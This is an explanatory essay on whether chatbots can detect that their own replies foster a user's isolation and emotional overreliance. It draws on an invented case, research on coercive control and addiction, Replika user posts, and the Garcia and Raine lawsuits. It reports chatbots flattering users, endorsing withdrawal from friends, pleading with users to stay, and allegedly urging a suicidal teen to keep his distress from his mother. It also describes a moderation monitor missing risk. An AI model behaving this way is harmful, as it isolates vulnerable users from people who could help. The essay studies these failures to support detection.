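# Whether a conversational AI can detect that it is driving an unhealthy relationship with its user

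## What it would mean for a chatbot to detect its own part

Some people talk to a chatbot for months about their private lives. Some of them come to depend on it, see less of other people, or let it make decisions they used to make themselves. Could the chatbot recognize such a relationship while its own replies are helping to produce it?

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. On a Monday, Nadia tells a chatbot that her friend Ruth forgot her birthday. The chatbot answers that this must have hurt and that her feelings make sense. On Thursday Ruth suggests dinner, but Nadia is tired, and the chatbot tells her that she doesn't owe anyone an evening. The next week Ruth writes that she misses Nadia, who always seems to be on her phone. When Nadia calls this unfair, the chatbot agrees that it is hard to hear criticism from someone who can't see how much she is dealing with, and adds that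 she can talk to it whenever she likes. Two weeks later Nadia mentions that she has stopped answering Ruth, and that the chatbot is easier to talk to anyway. It replies that it is glad she has a place where she feels heard.

Each of the four replies approves a further step away from Ruth. The chatbot never asks what Ruth might have meant, and in the last reply it agrees to take her place. A reviewer who graded the replies one at a time would probably still pass them all, because none contains a lie or an insult or tells Nadia to drop Ruth, and a good friend might have sent any one of them. A user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same drift, in which people feel justified in pulling away from their friends because ChatGPT keeps assuring them that their chosen path is right. The usual name for this habit is sycophancy,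 which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that most safety tests for language models score single replies, for example by checking whether the model refuses to give self-harm instructions. Such tests can miss a risk that builds up over many exchanges, each harmless on its own. Finding what went wrong between Nadia and her chatbot therefore requires reading their exchanges in sequence.

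### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one short piece of text at a time, each time computing which pieces are likely to come next and adding one. The text it can take into account is called its context window. During a chat, the window holds the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, with markers to show who wrote what. Before the conversation, there is usually a system prompt written by the company that runs the app, which the user normally doesn't see. The prompt may include instructions to keep answers short or to play a devoted boyfriend.

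So the model retains nothing about Nadia between replies. When her fourth message arrives, the model works from the text in the window, and that text is its only evidence about its own conduct. If she started a new chat each time, the earlier replies would be missing unless the app had a memory feature, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones.

Companies build two broad kinds of product on such models. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take on whatever task the user brings. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character to talk to, and their makers intend them for long social and emotional contact. Cheong, Chen and colleagues write in *Emotional Reliance on AI* that companion apps deepen engagement through memory, customizable personas and mirroring the user's emotions.

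People seek company from general assistants as well as companion apps. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes; 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws on a longitudinal OpenAI study in which a month of routine conversation with a general assistant, without prompts toward emotional topics, shifted people's preferences for support toward AI. A check confined to companion apps would therefore miss much of the relevant use.

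Estimates of how many people this concerns depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Three months later, Elon University found a figure of 27% among adult internet users, but for a much wider list of purposes that included amusing oneself. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. A pattern like Nadia's needs repeated contact, so the weekly and daily figures better indicate how many people it could affect.

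Users' own complaints are a weaker guide. In the Elon survey, 35% of respondents said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 6% said it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. Nadia might well complain that her chatbot agrees with her too much, but she probably wouldn't say it discouraged her from seeing Ruth, because it never did so explicitly.

### Reliance, overreliance and harm

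Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or for help in managing feelings. It is not harmful in itself. For example, someone might talk through a bad day with a chatbot and then sleep well. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Nguyen and colleagues, whose Taxonomy of Relational Risks classifies signs of both overreliance and harm, distinguish overreliance by the character of the reliance rather than the amount, for instance whether the user has trouble disengaging or increasingly puts the AI ahead of other people. They explain that overreliance on an AI's advice has a fairly clear test, which is whether the person followed advice that was wrong, but that comfort can't be checked this way because it has no right or wrong answer.

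Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through the user's relationship with the chatbot. Isolation, meaning reduced contact with other people, can count as relational harm only if the relationship contributed to it. A user who has lost touch with friends after moving to another city is isolated, but the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it.

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of conduct by which one party dominates another and restricts their freedom, with or without violence. The term comes from work on domestic abuse and is useful here because it, too, describes a pattern whose individual acts can look trivial or even caring. Nadia's case falls well short of coercive control, since the chatbot neither monitored her nor punished her for seeing Ruth. But in both, the person loses contact with others who might have told them that something was wrong.

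Neither frequent use nor affection is a sign of harm by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, has explicit rules for labeling dependency. An intensive conversation of 30 to 100 messages or more does not count without other evidence. Calling the AI a friend doesn't count either; the study scores attachment on a separate scale. Nor does preferring AI to other sources of help, as long as those sources remain available and working. That last rule makes sense for counting cases afterwards, but a chatbot that used it as a trigger would react late, because for most of the month Nadia still had Ruth, who was writing to her.

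There is also some evidence that why people use AI predicts problematic use better than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults about their motives for using AI and, a year later, measured their problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. Stronger motives of any kind, even practical ones, predicted more problematic use. The path from motives to problematic use through emotional use, such as turning to AI to manage feelings, was about three times as strong as the path through frequency of use (0.32 against 0.10 in standardized units).

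Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they could not establish which came first. Their scale for problematic use is derived from one that includes turning to the system to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which may account for part of the overlap. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale. The study gives a reason to look at emotional use more closely than at hours spent, but it doesn't show that emotional use is a symptom.

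### Four abilities

Self-detection means that the model holding the conversation recognizes that its own replies are contributing to an unhealthy pattern. To help Nadia, the model would have to see the pattern, trace it to its own conduct where warranted, judge that conduct fairly, and respond well. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

If asked to sum up the month, the model might correctly write that Nadia has withdrawn from Ruth and now confides mainly in the chatbot, but explain this only by Ruth's forgetfulness and Nadia's tiredness, leaving out its own part. It would have missed the step of attribution, which means deciding how much of a pattern is due to the model's conduct and how much to the user's circumstances.

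Researchers struggle with attribution too. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Unlike a survey, a chat log preserves the order of events and the exact words, but a chatbot still cannot tell from it what Nadia would have done if the replies had been different. The log also contains only her account of Ruth, who may be a poor friend.

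A model could correctly identify how it influenced a user and still misjudge whether that influence was healthy. It might recognize that its line about not owing anyone an evening was one reason Nadia skipped the dinner, yet rate that line as healthy support for her boundaries. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) warns that language models grading replies in mental-health conversations may make a similar error, rewarding politeness and apparent empathy even when a reply confirms a distorted belief. A model with this weakness would bring it to a review of its own replies, even if it had no bias toward its own work.

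Suppose the chatbot correctly judges that it has helped to cut Nadia off from Ruth, and announces that it will no longer discuss personal matters with Nadia. That response would be bad because it would take away the support she has left when she has the least support elsewhere. This worry has some basis in research that Nguyen and colleagues cite on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate. Users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A better reply might admit that the chatbot had heard only one side and had been quick to take it, ask what Ruth could have meant, and offer to help Nadia write to her.

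*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes a milder measure, in which systems notify users when a conversation moves from help with a task to emotional support. Such a notice would alert Nadia to the shift, but it would not correct anything the chatbot had already told her about Ruth.

A chatbot can also respond well without detecting anything. An app that reminds every user, every evening, to call a friend might have helped Nadia without recognizing anything about her. So a test of self-detection must check more than whether the reply was good.

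### The model in the conversation and the outside monitor

A company can assign detection to an outside monitor, a separate classifier or model instance that reads the conversation without taking part in it. The monitor may even be a second copy of the same model, but it receives Nadia's conversation as material to assess, with an instruction about what to look for. The model in the conversation has an instruction to be helpful, or to be Leo, and its immediate job is to write the next message to Nadia. If a monitor finds overreliance in a transcript, the signs are in the text, but the participating model might still miss them without an instruction to look for them. A monitor's alarm helps only once the company passes it to the model or to a person who can act on it.

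Advising a user about an abusive partner is yet another task. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband reads her messages and controls her money has already noticed something wrong, and she is describing his behavior, not the chatbot's. Nadia likes the chatbot and has no complaint about it, and the evidence against it consists of replies she was grateful for. A model could recognize coercive control in the woman's account immediately and still miss the drift in its own conversation with Nadia.

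In the Elon University survey, 20% of those who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had used it to assess whether their use was healthy or dependent. If a user asks this at the end of a long conversation, the model can examine its own replies in the context window. In a new chat without a memory feature, it has only the user's description, even though the same model may have taken part in the conversations described.

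A detector's recall is the share of real cases it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A low base rate, meaning that the condition is rare in the population being checked, reduces precision even when the detector is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Attachment is not the same as overreliance, but the figure can illustrate the problem. Among a million users, it would mean 1,500 cases. A detector with 90% recall would find 1,350 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would raise 9,985 false alarms, and its precision would be about 12%. That might be tolerable if an alarm led only to a friendly question, but much less so if it led the company to lock the account.

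## What clinicians count as dependence, isolation and coercive control

The most developed lists of signs a detector could look for come from research on two older problems, abusive relationships and behavioral addiction. Research on abuse mainly describes what one person does to another, while addiction research describes what happens to someone who keeps returning to an activity. Nadia's case may need both, because it involves the chatbot's replies as well as her growing preference for them.

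### Coercive control as a pattern

The sociologist Evan Stark set out the theory of coercive control in a 2007 book. Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, restate its definitions of coercion and control. Coercion is the use of force or threats to produce or prevent a particular response. Control secures obedience less directly, by depriving a person of things they need, exploiting them and laying down rules. Stark argues that the two together produce a "condition of unfreedom" that the victim experiences as entrapment.

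Elezaj (2021), summarizing a review of the book, adds that the theory is less about what men do to women than about what they prevent women from doing for themselves. That is hard to detect from a chat log alone. The dinner Nadia didn't have with Ruth appears in the log only because Nadia happened to mention the invitation.

The theory gained support in Britain partly because policing had failed. Stark and Hester describe research in Northumberland, where police treated each domestic complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Fewer than 4% of calls ended in a conviction or any other punishment. Each offence looked minor by itself, as each reply to Nadia does. England and Wales made coercive or controlling behavior a crime in 2015, and Scotland passed a broader law in 2018.

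A person responsible for abuse may describe it less reliably than the victim does. Stark and Hester cite interviews in which abusive men described their violent acts as unconnected incidents, which let them play down each one and blame the victim. Women who answered health surveys reported how often the abuse happened, how long it went on and how many forms it took. A chatbot may also consider one act at a time, even if it doesn't share these men's motives, because its task is always to write the next reply.

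Coercive control can involve little or no physical violence, so a chatbot's inability to hit anyone doesn't by itself put it outside the theory. Stark and Hester cite estimates that physical and sexual violence play little or no role in 25 to 30% of cases. They also describe an Arizona study of 965 separating couples. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence.

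Counselors often teach the pattern with a diagram, the Power and Control Wheel. According to The Duluth Model's *Why was the Power and Control Wheel created?*, staff at a domestic abuse program in Duluth, Minnesota, began developing it in 1984. They held focus groups with women whose partners had battered them and chose the tactics that most of the women had experienced. Power and control are at the center of the wheel, eight kinds of tactic form the spokes, and physical and sexual violence form the rim. SUNY Rockland's *Understanding the Power and Control Perspective Wheel* gives examples for each spoke. Isolation includes controlling whom a woman sees and talks to. Emotional abuse includes making her feel guilty or think she is crazy, and denial includes telling her that the abuse didn't happen.

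Group leaders also use the wheel to help men who batter identify their own tactics, which is a human precedent for self-detection. But the men have a list in front of them and a group to discuss it with, and a chatbot in the middle of a conversation has neither unless the company supplies them.

### Attachment that survives mistreatment

Traumatic bonding theory tries to explain why people stay attached to someone who mistreats them. It points to two conditions: a marked imbalance of power, and abuse that alternates with good treatment. The second resembles intermittent reinforcement, in which an unpredictable reward can keep someone trying for longer than one that comes every time.

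To test the theory, Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, then interviewed them again six months later. The intermittency of the abuse and shifts in the balance of power were the strongest predictors of attachment after the separation. After six months, attachment to the former partner had fallen by only about 27%, and the total amount of abuse, its intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment. These are correlations among women who had all left, so they don't prove that intermittent abuse caused the attachment.

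Women in more recent interviews describe a similar sequence. In a study by the researcher Lesiak, reported by Columbia Gorge News, every woman had met what Lesiak calls a "two-faced soulmate". Such a man was charming and often fiercely devoted at first, then alternated at random between cruelty and affection.

Nadia's chatbot doesn't fit this account, because it is warm every time. Her attachment looks more like a response to dependable comfort. A chatbot could still alternate between warmth and coldness, for example when a company updates the model or when a safety filter replaces an affectionate reply with a stiff one. We can't tell from Dutton and Painter's interviews whether such changes strengthen attachment to a chatbot, as they may between people.

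### Reliance as a behavioral addiction

*Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (Griffiths, 2013) describes the components model, which treats addiction to an activity, such as gambling or gaming, as a combination of six features. Salience means the activity has become the most important one in a person's life and occupies their thoughts even when they are doing something else. Mood modification is the buzz or sense of escape they get from it. Tolerance means they need more of it for the same effect, and withdrawal means they feel bad when they can't do it. Conflict can be with other people, with work or hobbies, or within the person. Relapse is a return to the earlier level of activity after a period of control.

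Griffiths does not treat loss of control as a separate component of addiction. He argues that some people, such as certain workaholics, love the activity and never try to cut down, so they have no failed attempts. A user who is happy with a chatbot could likewise become dependent on it without reporting a failed attempt to stop.

Griffiths also distinguishes people who love the activity itself from people who use it to escape another problem. He expects the second group's addiction to ease once they get treatment for the underlying problem. If Nadia talks to the chatbot mainly to escape a depression that began earlier, the depression explains part of her reliance, though the chatbot may still have made things worse by endorsing her withdrawal from Ruth.

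*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to the six-component model. The researchers gave 2,761 adolescents in Spain two widely used scales for problematic social media use, along with measures of mental health. Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and mood modification were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, while salience and tolerance were associated with less of all three and with higher life satisfaction and self-esteem. The researchers conclude that adding all six components into one score mixes enthusiasm with harm and leads to overdiagnosis. Two earlier studies found no link between salience or tolerance and psychological symptoms, but another found that these two components had links with stress and anxiety similar to those of the other four.

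The Spanish result concerns adolescents and social media, and its scales measure thoughts and urges rather than recorded hours. But it agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that frequency of use is a weaker guide than emotional use. This matters for detection because a rising message count is among the easiest signs to read from a log. The more telling components are harder to observe. Withdrawal happens while the user is away from the chatbot, and conflict happens with people like Ruth, so the chatbot has evidence of either only if the user mentions it.

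### How questionnaires measure control and attachment

Researchers have turned these accounts into many questionnaires. *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, a meta-analysis, found that the most common measure, a subscale on domination and isolation, appeared in 17 studies, and the next most common appeared in seven.

*Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale* (McLindon, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent attempt at a better measure of psychological abuse. The team reviewed more than 530 items from 31 existing measures and consulted experts, including survivors of abuse. They then tested a shorter list on 765 Australian women who had experienced at least one of the listed behaviors from a partner or former partner in the past year. The final scale has 20 items in four groups: severe psychological abuse, coercive emotional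 abuse, restrictive isolating abuse and financial abuse.

For each item, a woman reports how often it happened in the past 12 months, on a scale from 0 (never), 1 (once) and 2 (a few times) up to 5 (daily or almost daily). She counts as having experienced psychological abuse if she scores at least 1 point in the severe group or at least 2 in any other group. The team also asked how each behavior felt. Among women whose partner "tried to keep me from socializing with family or friends", 80% felt at least moderately controlled and 57% at least moderately scared. For the item "told me I imagined things or denied their own behavior", the figures were 72% and 53%.

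These cut-offs are low. A partner who tried a few times in a year to keep a woman from her friends would reach the cut-off by that alone. McLindon and colleagues set the cut-offs by agreement among themselves and say that further testing may change them. The cut-offs may work for a woman's report of what her partner did, but they would work badly for a chatbot, which may exchange thousands of messages with one user in a year and is likely to make a few clumsy remarks about a friend among them.

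An older instrument, the Controlling Behaviours Scale, has 24 items rated from 0 (never) to 4 (always). *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* lists its five domains as economic, threatening, intimidating, emotional and isolating control, the last of which includes checking up on the other person's movements. In *Investigating Violence and Control Dyadically in a Help-Seeking Sample from Mozambique*, women completed a revised version twice, once about their partner's behavior and once about their own, with possible totals from 0 to 96. People can therefore use such a scale to rate their own behavior, though they may not answer honestly.

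Scales for attachment to AI measure the user's feelings. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to an AI and used their accounts to write a questionnaire, which they tested on 673 Chinese users. The questionnaire has 20 statements, each rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). One is "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me," and others concern heartbreak if an update made the AI forget the user, comforting the AI when it becomes emotional, and sharing good news with it. People who saw the AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17.

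The scale has no cut-off for a harmful bond because its makers deliberately take no position on whether such bonds are good or bad. Among users with an emotional bond, higher scores went with a greater sense of flourishing (a correlation of 0.53). But the flourishing questions were about how talking to the AI made people feel, so anyone fond of their AI would tend to score high on both. A few statements mention the AI's behavior, but only to measure the user's reaction to it, and none covers friends or family. The score therefore can't show whether a user is becoming isolated. Nadia could lose Ruth with a score in the middle, and someone who sees friends every week could score high.

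### The markers in a transcript

The abuse scales cover a partner's conduct and the attachment scale covers a user's feelings, and a chat log holds some evidence of both. Two of the markers below come more from descriptions of victims' experience than from the questionnaires. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, a review of research on the coercion of women, describes victims who idealize the abuser and fear that they will never find anyone like him. These feelings are the victim's counterpart to a partner's claim to understand her as no one else does. The review also quotes a victim whose trust in herself had worn away: "I cannot make decisions." The table applies the markers to a chatbot, using invented examples.

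| Marker | In the chatbot's messages | In the user's messages | What no transcript would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of friends and family | "She doesn't seem to value you"; taking the user's side every time without asking about the other person's | Canceled plans and unanswered messages; the chatbot's verdict on a friend repeated as the user's own | What the friend did or meant; whether the friendship was already failing |
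| Claims of unique understanding | "Nobody gets you the way I do" | "You're the only one I can talk to" | Whether other people would understand if the user talked to them |
| Guilt at leaving | Sadness or pleading when the user says goodbye or mentions deleting the app | Apologies for being away; further messages after "I have to go" | Whether the user stayed out of guilt or for pleasure; the sleep or work lost |
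| Monitoring | Repeated questions about where the user is and with whom; objections to the answers | Accounts of the day's movements; requests for permission | Whether the user changes plans to avoid the questions; what data the company collects |
| Alternating warmth and coldness | Affection, then distant or hurtful replies, then affection again | "What did I do wrong?"; attempts to win back the earlier tone | Whether an update, a filter or chance caused the change |
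| Erosion of self-trust | Denial of something the chatbot said earlier; decisions made on the user's behalf | Requests to settle ever smaller choices; "I can't decide without you" | How the user decides things when the chatbot isn't there |
| Withdrawal and relapse | Often nothing; perhaps a warm welcome back | Mentions of restlessness without the app, or of a failed attempt to quit | How the hours away felt; why a gap in the log began and ended |

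The log is most complete for the chatbot's own conduct. A couple may never settle an argument over who said what, but a chatbot that denies having called Ruth selfish can check whether it did, as long as the earlier message is still in its context window. However, much of what clinicians would most want to know is in the last column. A chatbot could learn some of it by asking Nadia when she last saw a friend.

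Even when a chatbot's messages clearly match a warning sign, it takes judgment to decide whether they are harmful. If a chatbot tells a woman that her husband is controlling her because he reads her messages and holds her money, it is criticizing someone close to her, but she may need to hear it. Nadia's chatbot had much weaker grounds for siding against Ruth.

### Users who felt obliged to Replika

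Guilt at leaving has the most direct evidence from chatbot users, though it is old. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for users of the companion app Replika. The posts came from 500 usernames and were written between June 2017 and April 2021. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the posts instead of starting with a hypothesis.

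They found that many users behaved as if Replika had needs of its own. The app told users that it felt lonely and missed them when they were away. One user felt guilty for not talking to her Replika enough and pictured it waiting by the phone. Another reported that it "began to cry" when told of a plan to delete it. This user deleted it anyway, then asked the community how to cope with the guilt. Some users called their Replika clingy or toxic, and some said it resembled an abusive partner.

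Laestadius and colleagues define emotional dependence as an excessive attachment that continues even though the person finds it distressing. They argue that it differs from dependence on social media because the user takes the AI's perspective and tries to look after the AI, as people do in dysfunctional human relationships.

The posts also show how hard it can be to tell how much of an unhealthy relationship comes from the chatbot. Users often said Replika mirrored whatever they brought to it. One felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was the user's best friend. If Replika was mirroring this user, its needy messages came partly from the user's own mood and partly from a product that turned that mood into pleas for care. Most of the lonely users also said they had been lonely before they started using Replika.

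The study can't show how common any of this was, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicide", and people with strong feelings about an app are more likely to post about it. Replika at the time combined scripted dialogue with a version of GPT-3, a language model several generations older than those of 2026, and it sometimes told users that it was alive. The study is good evidence that a chatbot's apparent needs can make people feel obliged to it, but it doesn't describe how current models behave.

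More recently, Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people who were using systems such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Talkie in 2025. Five described guilt or anger toward the AI, and four described responding to its moods or comforting it. The study selected people because they had emotional ties to an AI, so the rate among ordinary users is probably lower. But none of the planned interview questions were about guilt, so some people who felt it may not have mentioned it. Researchers have since studied guilt-inducing farewell messages in controlled trials, which can separate the effect of the message from differences between the people who receive it.

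### Whether control requires intent

One objection to borrowing these concepts is that nobody in Nadia's conversation wants to dominate her, and the standard definitions involve intent. The Duluth Model defines battering as a pattern of actions that a person uses to intentionally control or dominate a partner. McLindon and colleagues note that most definitions of abuse require an intention to harm as well as the potential for it. *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale* (Wilson and Timmons Fritz, 2021) defines coercive control as the systematic use of demands, threats and surveillance to gain control over someone, and Nadia's chatbot did none of these things.

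Researchers disagree about how widely the concept of coercive control applies, even among humans. Stark ties the coercive control of women to inequality between the sexes, and thinks too little is known to say how it works in same-sex couples. Hester's research with Donovan, which included a survey of 746 LGBT people in Britain, found coercive control in same-sex relationships and that people experienced it in similar ways. A person's relationship with a chatbot is much further from Stark's original case than a same-sex relationship is.

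Defenders of the analogy can answer that the markers describe conduct and its effects, and that observers have to infer intent anyway. SUNY Rockland's text infers it this way, calling abusers' behavior purposeful because victims consistently report that it isn't random. That inference fails with a chatbot, because a model trained to agree with people will repeatedly side with them against their friends without any plan. But if the replies helped Nadia to stop answering Ruth, she has lost a friend whether or not there was a plan.

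Relying on effects can also miss cases like Nadia's, because the English offence requires the victim to show fear or distress and she feels neither. The Scottish test is instead whether the offender could reasonably have understood that the behavior would frighten or harm the partner. Neither law is about chatbots, but the Scottish test is useful for thinking about a company, which can study many conversations and may foresee harm that no single user has noticed.

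A company may also benefit from a chatbot's pleas. Laestadius and colleagues accept that Replika didn't mean anything by its pleas, but they point out that its developers stood to profit from heavier use and that the company seemed deliberately vague about whether Replika was sentient. This is a fair reason to distrust a chatbot that pleads with users to stay. It is a weaker reason to distrust one that criticizes a user's friends, because a company can profit just as well from someone who chats every evening and still sees friends, without wanting to control that person's life.

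Research on marriage describes a closer parallel than deliberate abuse. Stark and Hester describe interviews with divorcing mothers in which the most common form of control was "constraint through commitment," where one or both partners restricted each other, or themselves, to keep the marriage going. Only a minority described constraint through force, in which the husband took away his wife's freedom. The Replika users who stayed because they thought it needed them constrained themselves in much the same way, except that the need was only apparent and the product kept generating messages that expressed it.

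The objection therefore applies least to criticizing friends and family, making the user feel guilty for leaving, and claiming unique understanding. All three are visible in the chatbot's own words and can draw a user away from other people, whatever produces them. Erosion of self-trust still counts as an effect on the user, although it is harder to trace to the chatbot. Alternating warmth and coldness is worth recording where it occurs, but the idea that it binds users to a chatbot is still a hypothesis.

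Monitoring, as a sign of coercive control, mostly doesn't apply to cases like Nadia's. In a marriage, monitoring is controlling because the partner uses what he learns to restrict where his wife goes. A chatbot that remembers Nadia's plans and wishes her a good evening isn't doing that, though one that responded sulkily to them might be. Threats and punishment don't apply to cases like hers either, so "isolation" and "emotional overreliance" are more accurate terms for what happened to her.

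The choice of definition also affects whether a chatbot could detect its own part in isolating a user. In Nadia's case, it would do better to check which of her steps away from Ruth it had approved, and on what evidence. If it looked only for an intention to cut her off from Ruth, it would find none in the conversation and conclude that it was not at fault.

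## What the lawsuits allege and what their transcripts show

Families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that a chatbot deepened a relative's dependence, delusions or despair. Many of the suits follow a death. The families quote real conversations, unlike Nadia's, which is invented.

The complaints can serve as case reports, like the accounts doctors publish of single unusual patients. A case report can show that a pattern has occurred at least once, and quoted messages can show that signs of it were visible in the text. The complaints can't show how common the pattern is, because people whose conversations went well have no reason to sue. Lawyers also write complaints to win, and they choose which messages to quote. The claims are allegations until a court has tested them.

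### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

Garcia alleges that her son became withdrawn within months of starting to use the app and quit basketball at school. He talked most intensely to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that the character said it loved him, asked him to stay faithful and not take an interest in other women, and in its last messages urged him to come home to it.

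A plea for fidelity is an ordinary line for a fictional lover, and a model instructed to play one would tend to produce it. But the reader was a real boy, and the plea was for him to keep away from other people. The model could have detected this without any information about his life, because the evidence was in its own messages. It could have detected that he had left the basketball team only if he mentioned it.

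In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized chatbot memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her allegation is about how companies design these products, and it doesn't establish what the app had stored about her son or whether stored details shaped any particular reply.

The company first responded with a motion to dismiss based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. It argued that courts have consistently rejected claims over allegedly harmful speech, even speech blamed for a minor's suicide, and that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

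On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed and was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the ruling to encourage more suits but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. The ruling is not evidence either way on whether the chatbot harmed Sewell, because at this stage, as The Dispatch explains, a court assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether she could win on that basis. The parties later settled, and the settled Character.AI cases were dismissed in October 2026, so there was no trial at which a jury could have compared Garcia's excerpts with the full log.

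### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the law firm representing his parents, alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. It also alleges that in March he spent an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

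Several of the quoted messages closely match the markers of coercive control. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. Later, when Adam tried to let his mother notice an injury and she said nothing, the chatbot allegedly called her "the one person who should be paying attention" and told him that he was not invisible to it.

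Three days later, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, the chatbot allegedly told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and stop him. The chatbot allegedly asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you." It did offer to help him think about who else he might talk to, but the alternative it offered was to keep the matter between the two of them.

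As with Nadia and Ruth, the chatbot had only the user's side, so it could not know what Adam's mother had seen or how she understood their talk. But some of these replies are much easier to catch than anything the chatbot wrote to Nadia. One message asked a suicidal boy to hide a warning sign from his family, and a reviewer would fail it without knowing anything about the preceding months.

The quoted messages also give some evidence that the chatbot could recognize part of what was happening, at least when asked. In March, Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it allegedly answered that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he told it that nobody else knew about his attempts, it thanked him for his trust and called it heartbreaking to be the only one who knew. But nothing in the quoted messages shows that it attributed his confiding in no one else to its own replies,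 and less than a week later it was advising him not to confide in his mother.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, made the relationship closer. They say it stored his values, beliefs and tastes and used them to create the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any human could. They allege that it also recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", but that the accumulated evidence of danger had little effect on the replies because OpenAI's guidelines required the model to assume good intentions.

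### The messages OpenAI's moderation tool flagged

OpenAI also has a moderation tool, separate from ChatGPT, that scores messages and images for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They allege OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him.

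The family's lawyers present the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but they don't explain how they got the numbers when they cite them. OpenAI also offers the tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it later. Scores produced that way would show what the tool could have caught in 2025, which would be less damaging to OpenAI than evidence that it had the warnings on file.

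Adam's use was growing steeply along with the weekly number of flags. In April he was having more than 300 chats a day, or over 2,000 a week, so 20 flags a week would be about one for every hundred chats. That share may have changed little over the winter. A monitor that tracked only the share of flagged messages could therefore have missed an escalation that was clear in the weekly count, which matters more for a boy in danger.

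The tool's worst alleged failure involved a photograph Adam sent hours before his death. Anyone who had read the earlier conversations would have understood it at once, but according to the complaint, the tool scored it 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI's documentation, as the family quotes it, gives the tool an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content, but a tool with high overall accuracy can still miss many real cases when most of the material is harmless. Edelson PC also allege that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations for signs such as increasing isolation, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs". They don't allege that the company ran such an analysis on Adam's chats.

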